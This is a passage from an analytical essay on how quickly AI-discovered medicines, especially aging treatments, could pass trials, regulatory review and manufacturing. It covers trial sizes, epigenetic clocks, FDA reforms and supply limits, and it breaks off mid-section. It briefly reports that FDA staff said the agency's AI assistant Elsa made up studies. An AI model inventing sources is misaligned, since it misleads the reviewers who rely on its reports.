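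### The dispute over radical life extension

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension was implausible in this century. They defined "radical" as life expectancy continuing to rise by about 0.3 years every year, as it did for much of the twentieth century. They looked at the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed almost everywhere since 1990. At current death rates, on average 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places would reach 100.

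Each additional year of life expectancy is also harder to gain. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article about the paper on a site that campaigns for longevity research, death rates would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83. The article gives a figure of 20.3% for raising women's from 88 to 89, but that looks too high, since a cut of that size would normally add about two years. To reach a life expectancy of 110, medicine would have to eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

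National averages can hide places where progress has continued. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions. Gains in life expectancy slowed sharply after 2005 in the regions where it was lowest, but much less in the leading tenth of regions, where it rose by 77 days a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. The paper calls progress in the leading regions remarkably stable, but that is too strong for women, whose annual gain had been 60 days in the 1990s and 66 in the 2000s. Even if the 2010s pace held, adding 30 years to life expectancy would take about 140 years for men and 250 for women.

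Biologists who work on aging mostly accept the paper's data but object to its title. Steven Austad of the University of Alabama at Birmingham called the paper a compelling account of the recent past. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation for research on reversing aging, said the paper showed again that large gains would need breakthroughs against aging, but gave no reason for calling such breakthroughs implausible. Olshansky and his colleagues grant in the paper that the limits they describe "are not brick walls" and that treatments for aging might raise them. Austad and Olshansky have had a bet since 2000 on whether the first person to reach 150 had already been born, and both agree that Austad can win only if such a treatment arrives.

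De Grey is right that the data cannot show what a treatment for aging would do, because they come from decades when nobody had one. They do show that ordinary medicine is likely to add few years of life in the meantime. This helps the argument for faster AI in one respect, because if a superintelligence did find a way to treat aging, patients would gain years that they could not have expected from ordinary medicine.

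### How many deaths a trial needs

The most direct test of an aging treatment is whether fewer people die. By the formula given earlier for drug trials, researchers need about 65 deaths to detect a halving of the death rate and about 2,800 to detect a 10% cut. How long the deaths take to accumulate depends mostly on the participants' age:

| | Aged 85 | Aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug that halves the death rate (65 deaths)** | | |
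| People needed for a one-year trial | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Length of a trial with 10,000 people | 5 weeks | 1.8 years |
| **Drug that cuts the death rate by 10% (2,800 deaths)** | | |
| People needed for a one-year trial | 33,000 | 660,000 |
| Length of a trial with 10,000 people | 3.4 years | 24 years |

The times are measured from when everyone has joined, and they allow for the death rate rising as participants get older. Real trials would need more people, because 85-year-olds fit enough to volunteer die less often than others their age. If they died at half the usual rate, the one-year trial would need 2,000 of them, which is still fewer people than many heart trials have.

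So a trial in the very old could show within about a year that a strong treatment works. A trial of a treatment that reversed aging would need even fewer people. If the treatment gave 85-year-olds the death rate of 65-year-olds, a cut of about 80%, a few hundred participants would be enough.

David Allison, a nutrition researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, made a similar case at a public meeting in May 2026 on how the FDA could assess treatments for aging. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of the meeting, *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), reports that in his laboratory, counting deaths among many rodents over a short period gave much the same answer as waiting for most of them to die. He thinks the shorter method could also work in large human trials. Alexander Fleming, a former FDA official, doubted that trials based on mortality would be practical soon. Sandra Kweder, also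 a former FDA official, was not sure she agreed with him and cited Allison. In a preliminary survey by the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs a $101 million competition for aging treatments, many of the scientists and contestants opposed using mortality as the main measure.

The objection is reasonable for drugs with modest effects, which these people expect. It is weaker for the treatments Bostrom's argument depends on. Nir Barzilai of Albert Einstein College of Medicine told the same meeting that SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, had reduced mortality by about 40%. The same reduction may not occur in people without those diseases. But if it did, a one-year trial with about 1,700 people aged 85 could detect it.

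The calculation assumes that the drug lowers the death rate from the first day, but the benefit of a drug that only slowed aging would build up gradually. If such a drug halved the speed of aging in 85-year-olds, their death rate would be 4% below that of untreated people after one year and 19% below after five. Even with 10,000 participants, a trial would take about four and a half years to show that the drug worked, or nearly ten if the participants were 50. A treatment that slows aging could therefore give a 50-year-old 16 more years of life and still appear not to work in a one-year trial in very old people.

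Safety is harder to establish in the young than in the old. Halving the death rate of 50-year-olds would save about one person in 450 each year, so a side effect that killed one in 450 would cancel the whole benefit. Among 85-year-olds, the same treatment would save about one in 22, and the same side effect would cancel only a twentieth of the benefit. Kweder told the meeting that being "well-tolerated" may be enough for a drug that treats a disease, but not for one that healthy people might take for years. A one-year trial could not detect tumors that appeared only after ten years of treatment, however many people took part.

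### The metformin trial that never started

The best-known plan for testing an aging drug is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). Metformin is a cheap diabetes pill, and people who start taking it tend to live longer and get fewer diseases of old age than people on some other diabetes drugs. But these comparisons can be misleading because doctors may give metformin to healthier patients. Barzilai and his colleagues wanted a proper trial and discussed the idea with the FDA in 2015.

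*Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* describes the plan as a six-year trial with more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 80 who do not have diabetes. Researchers would look at several outcomes together, which according to *Metformin directly targets the H3K27me3 demethylase KDM6A/UTX* include heart disease, stroke, cancer, dementia and death, along with measures of how well people function. If one drug delayed all of these, it would probably be acting on something they share.

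Counting illnesses as well as deaths lets the trial detect a smaller effect. If 2.5% of participants died each year, a trial of 3,000 people would record about 420 deaths in six years, enough to detect a 24% cut in the death rate. If 5% a year either died or developed one of the diseases, it would record about 780 events, enough to detect an 18% cut in the combined rate. This improvement is useful because few people expect the drug to have a large effect, but the trial would still take six years.

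TAME was also meant to change the rules for drug approval. The FDA approves drugs for diseases and does not treat aging as one. According to *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials*, TAME could be the first study to make aging, or at least the build-up of several diseases, something a drug can be approved to treat.

Ten years after its designers proposed it, TAME had not begun, because nobody would pay for it, according to a *Science* article reproduced by the Barshop Institute (2026), a center for aging research in San Antonio. Metformin is out of patent, so no company stood to profit. Companies with newer drugs have a similar problem. Eric Morgen of the biotechnology company BioAge told the May meeting that such companies first seek approval for a single disease, because a trial long enough to show that people stay healthy for longer would cost too much. Lack of money, rather than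 biology or statistics, therefore held up the field's leading trial for a decade. A superintelligence that made its owners very rich might remove that obstacle quickly, as might a government.

### Can a blood test replace the wait?

Researchers would not need to wait for people to fall ill or die if they had a reliable surrogate endpoint for aging. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, formulas that estimate a person's age from chemical tags on the DNA in a blood sample. Scientists designed the first clocks to estimate calendar age and later ones to predict death or measure how fast people are declining.

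The newer clocks do respond to treatment. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, applied 16 clocks to samples from 51 studies of diets, drugs, supplements and medical procedures. Across the clocks, 19 of these treatments lowered people's estimated age, 5 raised it and 26 had no significant effect. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, 13 of the decreases and 3 of the increases remained significant. One clock, DunedinPACE, showed slower aging in 16 studies and faster aging in one. But the researchers compared people before and after treatment rather than with an untreated group, so other changes in their lives could explain some of the results. In the five studies of senolytics, drugs that aim to clear out worn-out cells, some clocks went up while others went down.

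A drug's effect on a clock may not predict how long the patient will live. Dyeing gray hair, for example, removes a sign of age without making anyone younger. *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* cites a genetic study that looked for DNA sites that help cause aging and found that no existing clock contained significantly more of them than chance would predict. Many of the tags that clocks measure may only reflect damage that happens elsewhere.

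A surrogate endpoint has to pass a stricter test. For cancer, *The Epigenetic Aging–Cancer Continuum* says that a treatment's effect on the clock must reliably predict its effect on patients' health. To check this, researchers need treatments known to work, and preferably some known to fail. The group that validated bone density had results from 50 trials. Aging researchers have almost nothing comparable because, as *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice* concludes, no drug has yet been proven to extend healthy life in people. Steven Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, told the May meeting that no measure of aging was a validated surrogate. None had met the lower standard of being "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

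ARPA-H set up a program called PROSPR to close this gap. It will spend up to $144 million over five years on seven teams. Its goal is trials that can measure the effects of aging in one to three years. A team at Columbia University will reanalyze past trials to find measurements that changed when people's health improved. Other teams will test drugs, including a new relative of rapamycin, a drug that lengthens the lives of mice.

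The most advanced of these projects is VITAL-H, a trial that the Barshop Institute (2026) will run. It will test rapamycin, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin and the weight-loss drug semaglutide in generally healthy people aged 60 to 65. The Paisano's *Barshop Institute investigates healthspan effects* reports that the trial will include 726 people and last three years. About 1% of Americans of that age die each year, so fewer than 30 participants are likely to die during the trial, far too few to show whether any of the drugs saves lives. The researchers will have to judge the drugs by how well participants move, think and feel.

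PROSPR's teams plan to combine such abilities into a measure called intrinsic capacity, which covers movement, thinking, mood, the senses and vitality (including grip strength). The FDA officials at the May meeting liked measures of this kind because being able to walk faster is a benefit in itself, whether or not it predicts a longer life. A working group that ARPA-H convened is more cautious. Its *Intrinsic Capacity Framework for Geroscience and Healthspan Trials* (2026) does not claim that intrinsic capacity is a validated surrogate for death or disability, or that a single overall score is ready to serve as the main result of a trial.

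The group cites a study that turned each of these abilities into an estimate of age and used it to predict deaths over 18 years. The estimates correctly predicted which of two people would die first about three times in four. But most of them also matched people's calendar age very closely, so much of this accuracy may come simply from older people dying sooner. Another drawback for prevention is that fit people in their early sixties often get full marks on standard tests of walking and balance, so a drug can't improve their scores.

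A superintelligence could probably design a better aging clock soon after launch, using existing health records and stored blood. But it could not finish validating the clock from records alone if nobody in them had taken a treatment that worked. The quickest way to get the missing evidence may be to give a strong treatment to 1,000 people aged 85, a kind of trial that many in the field dislike. Researchers would know within about a year whether the treatment reduced deaths, and they could use blood samples from the same people to see which clocks had predicted the result. Doctors could then use those clocks to guide treatment in younger people, although a clock that works at 85 might fail at 50, or with a different kind of treatment.

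A trial of a good drug can also fail because it measures the wrong outcome. Joan Mannick of Altos Labs described studies in which low doses of drugs related to rapamycin improved older people's response to flu vaccine and reduced their respiratory infections. A later trial counted respiratory symptoms of all kinds, including many unrelated to a confirmed infection, and it failed. Mannick thinks the choice of measure was part of the reason.

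### The first people to receive cell reprogramming

Most of the drugs in these trials would at best slow aging, while partial reprogramming is an attempt to reverse it. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could return adult cells to an embryo-like state, in which they can become any kind of cell. This would be dangerous in the body, because cells that lose their identity can form tumors. Partial reprogramming uses fewer of the genes or switches them on only briefly, in the hope that a cell will regain its youthful function and keep its identity.

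The American company Life Biosciences is testing this in people with a treatment called ER-100. In April 2026 a doctor in California injected it into one eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). By October the company had results for three people. The treatment appeared safe, and two showed early signs of better vision (Park, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, 2026). All three had received the first of the planned doses (The Biotech Times, *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma*, 2026).

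These results are too few to show much. If a treatment causes no serious harm in three people, its true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 63%. Scores on vision tests also vary from one visit to the next, and patients often score higher with practice. The eye is an unusually easy place to start, because it is small, largely sealed off from the rest of the body and simple to inspect. Treating a whole person would mean reaching the heart, the brain and most other organs without starting a tumor in any of them.

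Even so, the trial shows that a company can begin testing a rejuvenation treatment without an approved measure of aging. Glaucoma is a recognized disease, and doctors can tell within months whether a patient sees better. Companies could test similar treatments for failing kidneys or hearts in the same way, one organ at a time. Each success would help some patients, but none would show that people live longer, and the patients' other organs would still be old.

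If treatments arrive one after another, they might still add up to the "escape velocity" that Amodei mentions, which de Grey proposed two decades earlier in *Escape Velocity* (2004). The length of trials limits how well this can work. Halving an 85-year-old's death rate adds just under four years of life on average, so the next treatment would have to pass its trials and reach that person within that time.

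### Trials in dogs

Dogs offer a quicker test because they age about seven times as fast as people. They also share their owners' homes and many of their diseases. The American company Loyal is developing LOY-002, a pill meant to slow aging in older dogs, and its main trial has about 1,300 pets. In February 2025 the FDA's veterinary center agreed that Loyal had shown a reasonable expectation that the drug works, one of the requirements for selling an animal drug while the full trial continues. Academic researchers in the Dog Aging Project are testing rapamycin in a separate trial and aim to enroll 580 dogs. Loyal is also developing LOY-003 for large breeds, which tend to die young. *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026), a company announcement from November, describes that drug as still in early development.

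A trial of this size can measure survival itself. If 15% of untreated older dogs died each year, a trial with 1,300 dogs could detect a drug that cut the death rate by a quarter in about two and a half years. The result would need careful interpretation because most pet dogs die by euthanasia. A drug that made old dogs livelier could lead owners to wait longer to euthanize them, even if it didn't slow the underlying diseases.

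Success in dogs would be the first good evidence that a drug can delay death from old age in a large animal living outside a laboratory. It would not prove that the same pill works in people, who live longer and may already have some of the protection that the drug gives dogs. Researchers could also store the dogs' blood and see whether the dogs whose aging clocks slowed the most lived the longest.

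## Would regulators let treatments through sooner?

Before a treatment reaches patients, regulators decide what evidence the company must collect, and then they review its application. Collecting the evidence takes years and the review takes months, so changing the evidence they require could save far more time than reviewing applications faster.

### How long review takes

In 2025 the median new drug spent 266 days in review at the FDA and 420 at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), according to Walder Wyss' *Swissmedic* (2026), a law firm's summary of a study by the Swiss regulator. A drug now takes about ten years from first human trial to approval. If the FDA approved every drug on the day the application arrived, that would fall by roughly 7%, to about nine and a quarter years.

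Companies spend part of the review time answering regulators' questions. EMA has at most 210 days to assess an application, but it stops the clock while the company prepares its answers. The European Commission then has up to 67 days to make the final decision. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* puts the average total at 421 days, so if both bodies kept to their limits, companies spent an average of at least 144 days on their answers. AI could shorten that, except where a question requires a new experiment. Drugs that qualified for EMA's accelerated assessment took 209 days in all.

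Chinese rules allow 200 working days (roughly ten months) to review an ordinary application and 130 (roughly six months) for a priority one, also excluding the time companies take to reply. China approved 76 innovative drugs in 2025, up from 48 the year before (Li, 2026, *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals*). Median times for expedited reviews were similar across six regulators in 2024, ranging from 223 days in Canada to 251 in Australia, according to *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*, from RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. A company with a promising drug would therefore gain little by looking for a country with faster reviews, but it might gain years by finding one that requires less evidence.

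### Routes that ask for less evidence

Several American routes already let patients have a treatment before the usual evidence is complete:

| Route | Who can get the treatment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | Anyone with the condition, by prescription | A serious disease, an advantage over existing treatments, and an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit |
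| Emergency use authorization | People covered by the authorization during a declared emergency | Evidence that the product may work, benefits that outweigh the risks, and no adequate approved alternative |
| Expanded access | Seriously ill patients who have no good alternative and can't join a trial | Agreement from the company, the FDA and an ethics committee |
| Federal right to try | Patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved options | A completed phase 1 trial and the company's agreement, but not the FDA's |
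| Montana's experimental treatment clinics | Patients who give informed consent, whether or not they are dying | A completed phase 1 trial and a state license for the clinic |

Accelerated approval is the most important of these. The FDA introduced it in 1992, after AIDS patients campaigned for faster access to drugs. Companies developing cancer drugs use it often, and many get a drug to market after a single main trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The company then has to run another trial to confirm that patients benefit. Europe has a similar route, called conditional authorization.

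Emergency authorization made the COVID-19 vaccines available within a year, but US law limits it to emergencies involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents. A cure for heart disease would not qualify unless Congress changed the law.

The FDA grants about 99% of requests for expanded access, so its permission is rarely the obstacle. Companies often refuse to supply the drug, because they have made only enough for their trials or fear that a death outside a trial will complicate their application for approval. Right-to-try laws remove the need for the FDA's permission, but companies can still refuse, and few patients have used these laws.

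Montana has gone further. A 2023 law made people who aren't terminally ill eligible for right to try, and a 2025 law lets clinics get licenses to provide experimental treatments. A patient there could in principle receive a drug many years before its approval. But the federal ban on selling unapproved drugs across state lines still applies, and insurers are unlikely to pay. At the industry success rates given earlier, only about one in seven drugs that pass phase 1 is eventually approved. Not all the others are useless, but a customer would have no easy way to pick out the good drugs. In Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras with its own rules, the company Minicircle has sold a gene therapy for about $25,000 without a large trial to show that it slows aging.

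### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the FDA announced a voucher program to shorten review. Companies whose products served a national priority, such as an unmet medical need or more domestic manufacturing, could get a decision in one to two months. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, reviewers would look at parts of an application as they arrived and then discuss it with senior officials, under the same legal standards as before. The agency approved the lung cancer drug zongertinib 44 days after the company filed. Tumors had shrunk substantially in 76% of previously untreated patients, compared with 30% to 45% on standard treatment, according to the FDA.

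*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs had received vouchers by November 2026 and that 12 of them had been approved, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have been. The program may be over. No company has received a voucher since Marty Makary, the commissioner who started it, left in May. Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program, but the US health department denies this.

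Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the one-to-two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), congresswoman Diana DeGette objected that the program had no public criteria for choosing drugs. McGovern notes concerns that it favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as those on prices. These are good reasons to dislike this program, but they don't show that fast reviews have to be bad. The approvals are too recent for us to know whether reviewers missed anything.

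**One main trial instead of two.** The FDA has traditionally expected two large trials showing that a drug works. In February 2026 Makary and a colleague announced in a medical journal that one trial plus confirming evidence would be the new default. Former officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). In June the FDA published a formal draft (King & Spalding, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals*, 2026). Under the draft, a company can support its one trial with strong evidence from related diseases or drugs. Without such evidence, the trial itself has to be "highly persuasive", with a large and consistent benefit on an outcome that matters to patients. Even then, the FDA may ask for a longer or larger trial to check safety.

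This change would probably save more money than time, because companies often run their two trials side by side. It also isn't new in every field. Kristen Hege, who has developed cancer drugs since the 1990s, told BioSpace that she had never had to run two trials for approval. Two trials protect better against luck. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial at the usual threshold, and about a 0.06% chance of doing so in two. One trial could offer the same protection if it met a much stricter threshold, but for a drug of ordinary strength it would need about twice as many patients as a usual trial. A drug with a very large effect could meet that threshold easily, so the new policy suits the kind of drug Amodei expects.

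**Treatments for very few patients.** No company can run a large trial of a gene editor designed for one baby. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026) sets out what evidence a developer could offer instead. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), the developer must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and target it directly. The draft is not binding and does not change the legal standard for approval (McDermott, *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*). The framework could matter a great deal to people with rare inherited diseases but would do little about the most common causes of death.

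**Earlier first trials.** *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's reform plan, compares how quickly trials start in the US and Australia. In Australia, where companies only have to notify the regulator of most early trials, a trial can begin fewer than 70 days after the company submits its final plan. The FDA isn't much slower at this stage, since it has 30 days to object once a company applies. But ethics approval and contracts can add up to 13 months, and companies take an average of 380 days to go from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to applying. They spend part of those 380 days on animal tests and manufacturing work that they would need to do anywhere.

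If the United States copied only the notification rule, it would save about a month. Requiring less data could save more. The FDA estimates that companies could start first trials 6 to 12 months sooner if they submitted only the manufacturing information those trials need, which is about as much time as a voucher saved. The agency has also proposed reducing animal testing for antibodies and some cancer drugs, and in September it replaced references to animal tests in its rules with wording that also covers cell and computer models. A pilot program for faster first trials took applications until October 30, so it has no results yet. Teslo, who favors the Australian system, would let the FDA keep stepping in for high-risk treatments such as new kinds of gene therapy, so a superintelligence's most original ideas might gain the least.

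**AI in review.** In 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. The agency quoted a reviewer who said Elsa cut a three-day task to minutes, but other employees told CNN that it made up studies. AJMC's *5 Key Regulatory Shifts From Makary's Era at the FDA* (2026) lists AI in review among Makary's main changes. Yet the trade publication Pink Sheet found that review times in 2025 stayed close to the goals agreed with industry. Reviewers tend to finish near their deadlines, so faster reading may not lead to earlier decisions until the deadlines get shorter.

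Most of these reforms are drafts or pilots that a new commissioner could drop, so a company planning a four-year trial can't rely on them lasting until the trial ends. In July 2026 DeGette said the FDA had told her that several policies Makary's team had announced in journals and elsewhere were not official policy. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* covers the reversal under Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner.

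### Amodei's reforms and the danger of overload

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues for stricter rules on AI and more flexible ones for the medicines it helps create. He expects many more drug candidates, larger effects, treatments for diseases that have never had any, and new types of therapy. He worries more about regulators failing to keep up than about them missing important risks.

Besides the early standards for simulations, he wants agencies to prepare for AI that validates biological measurements and develops surrogate endpoints, especially for aging and diseases that destroy brain cells. He also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval" for treatments that turn out to work extremely well. He doesn't say what these mechanisms would be or how strong the evidence would have to be.

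The FDA has begun to do some of this. It has drafted guidance on using computer models to choose the first human dose, and its June draft accepts comparisons with patients outside the trial if doctors know the disease's normal course well and the drug's effect is too large for bias to explain. This is a small version of what Amodei is asking for, and the requirement for a large effect again favors strong drugs.

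His warning that AI could overload the regulatory system is plausible, even though trials take up most of the 7 to 8 years that he says drugs typically spend in the pipeline, because a queue of applications can grow quickly. In 2025 the FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*, and sent rejection letters for 18 (FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*). If the center can handle about 60 applications a year and AI doubles the number it receives, 180 drugs would be waiting after three years, and a new one would wait three years for its review to begin. Review, including that wait, would then be one of the longest parts of the process, up from 7% of it now.

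The agency is poorly placed to handle such a surge. It lost 3,500 jobs in early 2025, according to DeGette, and although it is hiring, it still had more than 1,000 open positions in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Companies pay more than $4 million to submit a new drug with trial data, so more applications would bring in money for more staff, but training them takes time. AI is probably the best solution. A superintelligence could check the data in a long application and find errors in minutes, and officials could test it first on old applications whose outcomes they know. Officials would still have to inspect factories and take responsibility for the decision.

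### When early approval goes wrong

Regulators have reason to ask for so much evidence, because companies sometimes think a drug is ready for approval when it isn't. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency recommended 104 medicines and rejected 7, including treatments for Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease. Companies withdrew another 20 applications, mostly because their data were too weak.

Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints often aren't later shown to help patients. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 10 of the 46 had been withdrawn, and later trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20. Removing a drug can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work,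 but it stayed on the market until 2023. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

Most of those cancer drugs had modest effects, and Amodei could reply that excellent ones would fail less often. That is true if the large effect is on survival or symptoms, but it isn't a safe assumption if the effect is on a surrogate. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that were linked to sudden death. A trial then enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats had fallen by at least 80% on the drugs, and randomly assigned them to continue or to take a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 people on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

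Some people also fear that one disaster would make the public refuse later treatments that work. There is some evidence for this from the Philippines, which in 2016 began giving a new dengue vaccine to more than 800,000 children. The following year, the manufacturer announced that longer follow-up had shown a higher risk of severe dengue in vaccinated children who had never had the disease before. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. If people came to think of AI-designed drugs as a single group, as many Filipinos seem to have done with vaccines, a death caused by one could make them wary of hundreds of others. A letter published by CSPI (2026), a consumer group, opposes the FDA's vouchers partly because its signatories think such short reviews endanger patients.

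Slow approval also kills people, but hardly anyone notices because nobody can identify who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. Patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified and may sue, so regulators have more reason to fear approving too soon than too late. Good monitoring makes early approval safer. In April 2021, American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million doses. Monitoring works best for harms that appear quickly, as those did.

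### Would approval hold up a treatment that plainly works?

Regulators probably wouldn't hold up a treatment for a deadly disease for long. The first patient took imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia, in June 1998. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who had the early form of the disease and took an adequate dose. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it, following a review of about ten weeks. The decision was right, since most patients who take imatinib now live about as long as other people. If a superintelligence produced many drugs this good, today's rules would let them through several years faster than an average drug.

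Approval for one disease can also make a treatment available for other uses, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose. People who wanted a rejuvenation treatment might not have to wait for the FDA to recognize aging as a disease. If the treatment won approval for kidney failure, a willing doctor could give it to a healthy 70-year-old, who would probably have to pay for it.

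Regulators would be a much greater obstacle to drugs for people who are still well, such as the dementia-prevention pill discussed earlier. An agency that insisted on seeing fewer cases of dementia before approving the pill would delay it for many years, even if a superintelligence had been right from the start that it worked.

Even a few months of review could lead to many deaths if the drug is very good. If a pill prevented half of the 9.5 million deaths a year from ischaemic heart disease, and everyone who needed it could get it on the day of approval, cutting review from 266 days to 44 would save about 2.9 million lives. But no company could supply the whole world that quickly. If factories needed another year to make enough pills, most of those patients would be waiting for pills to be made rather than for approval.

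## Making enough and reaching every country

Making enough of an approved treatment has taken from a few months to many years, depending mostly on the kind of treatment. Getting it to most people who need it in poor countries has often taken two decades.

### Pills, injections and living cells

Pills are the easiest to make, because chemical plants produce the active ingredient in large tanks and can often switch from one drug to another. If a billion people each took 50 mg of a new drug a day, manufacturers would have to make about 18,000 tonnes a year. They already make well over 100,000 tonnes of paracetamol a year. Most new drugs take more steps to make than paracetamol does, but the quantity alone isn't a serious obstacle. Companies can also start production before approval if they are willing to risk the money. At the end of 2024, Eli Lilly held about $550 million worth of drugs it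 could not yet sell, mostly its weight-loss pill orforglipron.

Biological drugs, which come from living cells, are harder to make. To produce an antibody, companies grow altered hamster cells in steel tanks for about two weeks, purify the protein the cells release, and fill sterile vials with it. A new plant usually takes three to five years to build and pass inspection. A typical patient on the Alzheimer's antibody lecanemab needs about 18 grams a year. Treating all 57 million people with dementia worldwide at that dose would take about 1,000 tonnes a year, probably more than ten times the current output of all antibodies. If a superintelligence's cure for dementia needed doses that large, most patients would wait years for it.

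The shortage of GLP-1 drugs lasted almost three years, even though the companies had strong reasons to end it. The FDA approved Wegovy, the weight-loss version of semaglutide, in June 2021. The shortage began in March 2022 for Wegovy and in August 2022 for Ozempic, the diabetes version, according to ALBME's *Repost-FDA Declaratory Order* (2025), a notice from Alabama's medical board. The FDA (2026) declared it over in February 2025, two months after declaring an end to the shortage of Eli Lilly's similar drug, tirzepatide. Filling the syringes was part of the problem. A contractor that filled them for Wegovy had to stop work in late 2021 because of quality problems. In December 2024 the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, bought three existing filling plants for $11 billion, and it is building another in North Carolina that it expects to finish between 2027 and 2029.

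Even then, the shortage had ended only in the sense that the FDA judged supply to meet American demand, and a list price of more than $1,000 a month kept many people who could have benefited from asking for the drug. In December 2025 the WHO published a guideline on these drugs. The limbic's *WHO issues conditional support for GLP-1RA obesity treatment* quotes the people who wrote it as saying that even the highest forecast of production would cover only around 100 million people, less than a tenth of those with obesity. PAHO's *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines* gives a similar projection for 2030.

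Some pills could prove that forecast too low, but semaglutide tablets require far more of the drug than injections do because the gut absorbs so little of it. A year of the daily 25 mg tablet contains more than 9 grams of semaglutide, over 70 times the roughly 125 mg in a year of weekly Wegovy injections. Orforglipron is a simpler molecule that chemical plants can make without cells, so its supply should be easier to expand.

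COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of fast production. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses in 2021, roughly twice the world's output of all vaccines in a normal year before the pandemic. Governments had paid in advance, and companies converted existing plants. BioNTech bought one in Marburg, Germany, in the autumn of 2020 and had approval to make its vaccine there by the following March. The site came with suitable equipment and about 300 trained workers. Production of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine also depended on 280 materials and components from 86 suppliers in 19 countries. Vaccines are easier to supply than many drugs because each person needs only a few doses. Eleven billion injections of a weekly drug would supply only about 210 million people for a year.

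Therapies made from a patient's own cells are the slowest to expand because each batch treats one person, so treating twice as many people takes about twice the work. CAR-T therapy for blood cancers went on sale in 2017, but the transplant doctor Miguel-Angel Perales told Targeted Oncology (2025) that only an estimated 20% of eligible patients in the United States and Europe were getting it. BioProcess Online (2025) puts the price at $300,000 to $500,000. The IQVIA Institute studied seven rich countries and found concerns in all of them about hospital capacity, including staff, intensive-care beds and appointments for collecting cells. OncoZine cites a study in which patients who lived two to four hours from a treatment center were 40% less likely to receive the therapy.

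Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, is reaching patients even more slowly. It treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders, and costs $2.2 million in the United States. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, and a factory edits them over several months. The patient then has chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells before doctors return them. British regulators approved Casgevy in November 2023, and 39 patients had received it by the end of September 2025, according to CRISPR Therapeutics, one of the companies behind it. The company estimates that about 7,300 people have the two diseases in Italy alone. Numbers are rising, and the Thalassaemia International Federation reports 64 infusions in 2025 as a whole, with 301 patients starting the process. But nearly 8 million people have sickle cell disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa,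 where few hospitals could give the chemotherapy safely even if the edited cells were free.

Cheaper manufacturing helps somewhat. An Indian company sells a CAR-T therapy for about $50,000, and some hospitals now make their own. Altering the cells inside the body with an injection, as KJ Muldoon's doctors did with his liver, would help much more, because a factory could then make one product for everyone. Several companies have begun early trials of CAR-T treatments that work this way. A superintelligence might help most with manufacturing by choosing designs like this from the start, because that requires invention rather than new hospital beds.

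### How long poorer countries waited

For four important treatments, the gap between rich and poor countries ran to years, and for two of them it lasted about two decades:

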